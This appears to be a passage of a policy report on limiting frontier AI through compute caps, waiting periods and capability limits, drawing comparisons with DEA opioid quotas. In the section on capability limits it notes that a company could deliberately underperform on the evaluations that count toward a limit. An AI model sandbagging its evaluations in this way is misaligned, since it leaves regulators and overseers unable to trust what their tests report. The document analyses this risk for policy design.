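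The proposal caps capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute, so the amount allowed grows with the company. A company with 100 units of compute that uses 64 for this research would have to cut that to 15. If its total later reached about 427 units, it could use 64 again. A cap set as a fixed number of chip-hours would not rise in this way. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They consider that too short to make AI safe and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

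Enforcement would depend on detailed records. The original version, which Dean and Larsen (2026) posted under the same title, would have companies log the chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data for every job, and an independent auditor would check the log. Someone would also have to decide what counts as research on capabilities, and a company close to its limit would have an incentive to classify a borderline project as safety work.

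Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra checks. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

### Waiting periods and limits on capability

Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has been about "pacing" AI. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. A policy can do this without limiting how much compute anyone uses. Others use the word more loosely, and Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it means in practice.

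Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known proposal of this kind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

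The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. It does not limit volume, so the company could meanwhile buy more chips, train larger models and sell as much AI as it liked. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially, or loosen the limit by allowing exceptions or treating fewer new models as "significantly" stronger.

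Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of the wait if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If Anthropic continued, Lifland would expect a delay of about two weeks for the first milestone and four weeks for the second. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

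Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he trusts caps on research compute more than Amodei does. Amodei would instead let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic would have to obey either kind of law, but Amodei's would let it expand its computing capacity as long as the government did not judge its models too risky.

A cap on research compute and a waiting period would also fail in different ways. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the cap as about equal to the waiting period or slightly better, mainly because it would slow research at once. But elifland and romeo think the waiting period would be more useful in the long term, and they would combine the two if politics allowed. They also consider a freeze, which would bar companies from using any model above a fixed capability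 level for AI research.

Congress has started to consider limits on capability too. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, followed by a discussion draft. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

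The draft's speed limit would apply to what AI can do, regardless of how much compute a company needed to achieve it. The regulator would need a measure of capability that companies accepted and could not easily game. Kilograms and megawatts are easy to measure, but two tests of the same model can show very different amounts of improvement. A company that expected to reach its limit could also deliberately underperform on the tests that counted.

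Hashim and colleagues compare the draft with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. That power would apply to individual models, so a company with approval could run its model on any number of chips.

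## Would a cap on AI computing be raised in the same way?

A cap on AI computing would probably loosen over time, as the opioid quotas did, but officials might never have to raise it. DEA had to publish a new order each time it let companies make more oxycodone. A cap on the compute used to train AI models would weaken without any order, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. A government that wanted to hold AI capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap, and companies could defeat that effort by blocking the cuts.

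No government has capped total AI computing, so claims about how officials would behave under a cap are inferences from opioid quotas and a few other cases. But there is direct evidence about rising efficiency, the money companies have committed, and how few factories make AI chips.

### Need or danger as the standard

The DEA's quotas rose with sales because the law required the agency to provide for need, and the agency estimated need mainly from sales. A law that required a regulator to allow enough computing for American business would very likely have the same result. Companies would report how busy their chips were and how many customers were waiting, and the regulator would raise the next year's cap.

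Demand for AI computing is also growing much faster than demand for oxycodone did. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its use of compute quadruples each year as its spending does, a 25 percent buffer like DEA's would cover about two months of growth, compared with about 20 months for the oxycodone quota at its 2002–2013 growth rate. A cap based on last year's AI use would therefore restrict use almost at once, and the regulator would face requests to quadruple it.

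A cap based on danger doesn't have to follow demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, proposes a cap of 10^24 operations on the largest training run. The figure is deliberately conservative because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Developers had already exceeded it. The paper cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The cap would have been binding from its first day, like the amphetamine quota of 1972.

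Officials can't derive an exact number from the danger either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a level above which training would be illegal, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An official could raise the strictest cap a hundredfold and still be stricter than two of the four. Scher and colleagues would let governments change their threshold after the agreement took effect, so a cap first based on danger could later come to follow demand, as the amphetamine quota did.

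### What companies know

An AI regulator would depend on companies for forecasts, as the DEA did. Developers know better than anyone how much compute they plan to use and what it will let their models do. Most keep secret how much compute each model used, for competitive reasons, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some companies have begun to publish more. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training, so lower is better. But OpenAI tested the models on text from its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores from different companies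 are hard to compare, because their models split text into different units and learn from different data.

A regulator could count chips and measure electricity for itself. That would help it catch companies that broke the cap, but it wouldn't help it decide where to set the cap. The DEA could measure oxycodone to the gram, but it still set the 2013 quota at more than two and a half times what the country bought.

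### Blame, China and money already spent

If a cap on AI computing were too low, officials would soon hear about it. Companies would cancel projects, customers would wait or pay more, and politicians would count the lost jobs. But nobody could point to a serious accident that the cap had prevented.

Unequal blame could raise the cap a lot because the uncertainty is so large. Suppose officials think the largest safe training run is between 10^24 and 10^27 operations, with each factor of ten equally likely. If they expected as much blame for a cap ten times too loose as for one ten times too strict, they would choose the middle of the range, about 3 × 10^25. If they expected nine times as much blame for strictness, they would choose about 5 × 10^26, which is about 16 times higher. These weights are invented, but an AI regulator could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, whereas FDA's forecasts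 for oxycodone and hydrocodone missed by less than 6 percent on average.

This pressure may be weaker for AI than it was for opioids. An accident involving one company's model might be much easier to trace to a loose cap than an overdose was to a quota, and a government could tighten the cap very quickly afterward.

Competition with China would add a pressure that the DEA never faced, since no foreign country gained an advantage when the United States made less oxycodone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think a company in another country would catch up within a couple of years. American companies would therefore have a serious argument for raising a cap that applied only in the United States.

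They would also have a great deal of money at stake. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. If a cap left even 5 percent of that spending without a use, the companies would have committed $150 billion for nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) predicts that investments like these, together with lobbying and society's growing dependence on AI, will make restraint harder, though their effect on a future regulator is still uncertain.

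A regulator might want to raise the threshold to reduce its own workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, which could overload the agencies that check them. The forecast may be too high, since outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training threshold at which regulation applies from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, IT之家 reported, although the company expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. The drug companies wrote to DEA asking for higher quotas, so Anthropic's proposal is some evidence against the analogy. But the threshold is not a cap, and a company's request for a cap below the size of its own next training run would be stronger evidence.

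### Harmful and useful computing

A national limit on chip-hours would apply to a hospital's work and a hacker's alike, just as a limit on kilograms of opioids applied to both cancer patients and pill-mill customers. The problem is probably worse for AI, because harmful use can require very few chips. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few can run it once trained, so someone who needed eight chips could still get them after a deep cut in the national total.

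A cap would also raise the price of computing, and high prices don't reliably push out the worst users. A criminal group that makes money from hacking could outbid a university laboratory.

Limits on single training runs are better targeted, since making a new frontier model does take many chips at once. But developers can adapt a finished model to a new purpose with little compute, typically less than 1 percent of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is under 10^24, so the new run could be legal even under MIRI's strict limit on training from scratch. For this reason, MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for additional training. Developers can also gain capability that isn't reflected in the training total by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model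 work longer on each question.

### A cap that loosens by itself

A kilogram of oxycodone made as many tablets in 2015 as in 1993, and each tablet had the same effect, whereas the capability a developer gets from 10^26 operations keeps rising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains the usual way to measure this increase. If an old method needs three times as much compute as a new one to reach the same result, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three.

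Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly these gains add up. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They then looked at three families of LLaMA models, from the company Meta. Within each family, Meta had used one training method at several sizes, so the differences showed how much capability rises with compute alone. Ho and colleagues attributed the rest of the rise among leading models to better methods:

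**yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6**

Here 0.297 is the yearly rise in capability with compute held constant, and 0.168 is the rise from using e times (about 2.7 times) as much compute.

With a sixfold gain each year, a fixed cap of 10^26 operations would allow as much as 6 × 10^26 of today's operations after one year and 3.6 × 10^27 after two. To hold capability constant, a government would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level each year. The table shows how these figures change with the rate. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold, and Ho and colleagues get 20-fold from the LLaMA 3.1 family alone.

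| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of a fixed 10^26 cap after two years, in today's operations | Cap that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 20 | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At a sixfold gain a year, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest proposed bans amounts to less than four years of progress. Ho and colleagues also found that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale. Better methods alone would add about 0.3. If methods kept improving at the same rate, more than half of the progress would continue with training compute frozen.

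A cap of 10^26 operations per model would already restrict rather little. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, so the cap might have restricted the most powerful ones.

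### How reliable the sixfold figure is

The central estimate of six has a range from 1 to 50. Two of the LLaMA families give rates of about four and five, and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious. They got about nine when they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods at each date.

They assumed that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but didn't have enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues tested important methods from those years by removing them from small models, and added published estimates for others. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Over 11 years, that is a gain of at most 1.5 times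 a year, compared with about 2.5 times a year in the earlier estimate.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only with large amounts of compute. The older LSTM design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, 88 percent of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data.

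This helps a cap in one way, because better methods would help a group hiding a few dozen chips less than they help a large company. But some of the methods would still give their full benefit just below a high cap, so a cap of 10^26 could loosen quickly even if a cap of 10^20 did not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the size of the distortion depends on how people measure progress. He thinks it is small if companies compare methods every few months, as he guesses they do.

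More recent data suggest that the pace may have increased. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, used OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity, a form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better methods were the reason, an efficiency estimate from 2025 would be too low for 2026. But loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so the faster decline can't be converted directly into an efficiency rate.

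The new slope is also based on less than a year of data. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the faster pace might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

A cap on compute could slow the search for better methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this on 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as eight H100 chips, and nine took almost no training compute. The study counted only published experiments, so it leaves out failures and the secret work of the largest companies. The compute used to develop new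 methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow research more in future. Still, the efficiency gains would probably continue under any cap that large companies could tolerate.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to control than pills in some respects. A few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones, and those factories depend on a few suppliers for memory and chipmaking machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A regulator would have far fewer places to watch than DEA does.

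But a chip, unlike an oxycodone tablet, keeps working for years after it is sold, so total computing capacity could keep growing even if a government halved chip sales. A limit on chip-hours would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to monitor chip use as well as sales.

Other countries can also build data centers or buy smuggled chips. DEA's zero quota for methaqualone did not end the street trade while foreign factories kept making the powder, and AI models are easier to move across borders than powder. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Barnett thinks it is difficult to regain control of chips once they have spread, and almost impossible to reverse progress in methods.

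More efficient training also makes the counting harder. As training takes less compute, a government has to monitor more of the world's chips to detect the same model, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Having large, visible sites would therefore help monitoring less, even if nobody built hidden ones.

### Ways to keep a cap from loosening

Congress could fix the cap in a statute, as it did for sulphur dioxide, so that no agency could raise it in response to company forecasts. But a ton of sulphur dioxide does about as much damage in one year as in the next, while a fixed number of operations produces a stronger model every year, so companies would only need to block any new law to tighten the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to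 mitigate risk". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, 2025) recommends building in ways to update the number and even to replace the measure, but a regulator could use that flexibility to loosen the cap.

The law could cut the cap to a sixth every year unless Congress voted to stop, so the cap would stay strict if Congress did nothing. However, the schedule could easily be wrong. If efficiency only tripled each year, the cap would be worth a quarter of its original value after two years. If efficiency rose twentyfold each year, it would be worth 11 times as much as it was originally.

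The cap would also become harder to enforce as it fell. Starting from 10^26, five yearly cuts would lower it to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to find clusters that a small business could afford. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and Barnett thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Those restrictions would be more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

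A government could limit what models can do, so that it wouldn't have to convert operations to capability. Under a similar proposal from Pachocki, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

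One drawback of limiting loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Companies under a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss could have permitted nearly all of the progress in between.

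*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators or a panel of experts lower the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. If a new model needed a third of the compute, they could divide the cap by three. The panel would respond to evidence faster than Congress, but it would learn about new methods from the companies that invented them, and a company could keep a method secret to avoid a cut. Even an independent panel would need the right instructions. DEA officials were free to refuse increases in opioid quotas, but they were setting the quotas according to need.

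A regulator could publish each AI company's share of the cap, whereas the DEA keeps each drug manufacturer's quota secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them, so companies can evidently publish such data. Publishing shares would reveal some commercial information. A company could also point to a competitor's larger share and ask for the same, which might push the total up.

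**A burden of proof.** A law could leave the cap where it was until a company showed that a larger training run would be safe. Under the opioid quotas, companies usually cited demand, and DEA had to find grounds to refuse them. If companies had to prove safety instead, delays would leave the cap in place, which favors caution. This would also hold up useful projects and favor large companies, which can pay for long safety studies. The rule would apply only to requests to raise the cap, so it would not address efficiency gains under the existing cap.

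**A reserve for shortages.** A regulator could hold back some chip-hours for hospitals or emergency services. Computing suits a reserve better than medicine does, because a working data center can switch customers far faster than a factory can make a new batch of morphine. Leaving the reserved chips idle would be expensive. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year, so a 5 percent reserve would cost it about $2 billion. Companies could run less urgent work on the reserved chips and give them up in an emergency, but they would soon depend on that extra computing. DEA's 25 percent buffer shows how a reserve can turn into a higher limit.

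No country has tried these remedies on AI computing. The evidence for a fixed number comes mainly from limits on sulphur dioxide, and the case for the other remedies is inferred from what went wrong at the DEA. Combining a scheduled decline with a burden of proof would address the two main ways a cap could loosen, but the cap would hold only as long as governments could find the smaller computing clusters.

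### The case against any cap

Even supporters of a cap admit that it would have large drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the US lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian control. They think the danger of human extinction justifies this. Someone who considers that danger remote has little reason to agree, and the history of opioid quotas can't settle the question.

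A cap could also lead companies toward methods that are harder to supervise. Lorica would rather track how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. If a cap ended suddenly, there could be a jump as companies applied all the methods they had found while it was in force. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar happened there in 2026 without any legal limit.

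*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds as perhaps the only workable substitute until government agencies can assess the risks of AI systems directly. The defense is strongest for rules that require companies to register a model, because a badly chosen threshold would mean some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap set too low could stop a useful project. For rules that restrict what companies do, the paper calls for carefully weighing costs and benefits.
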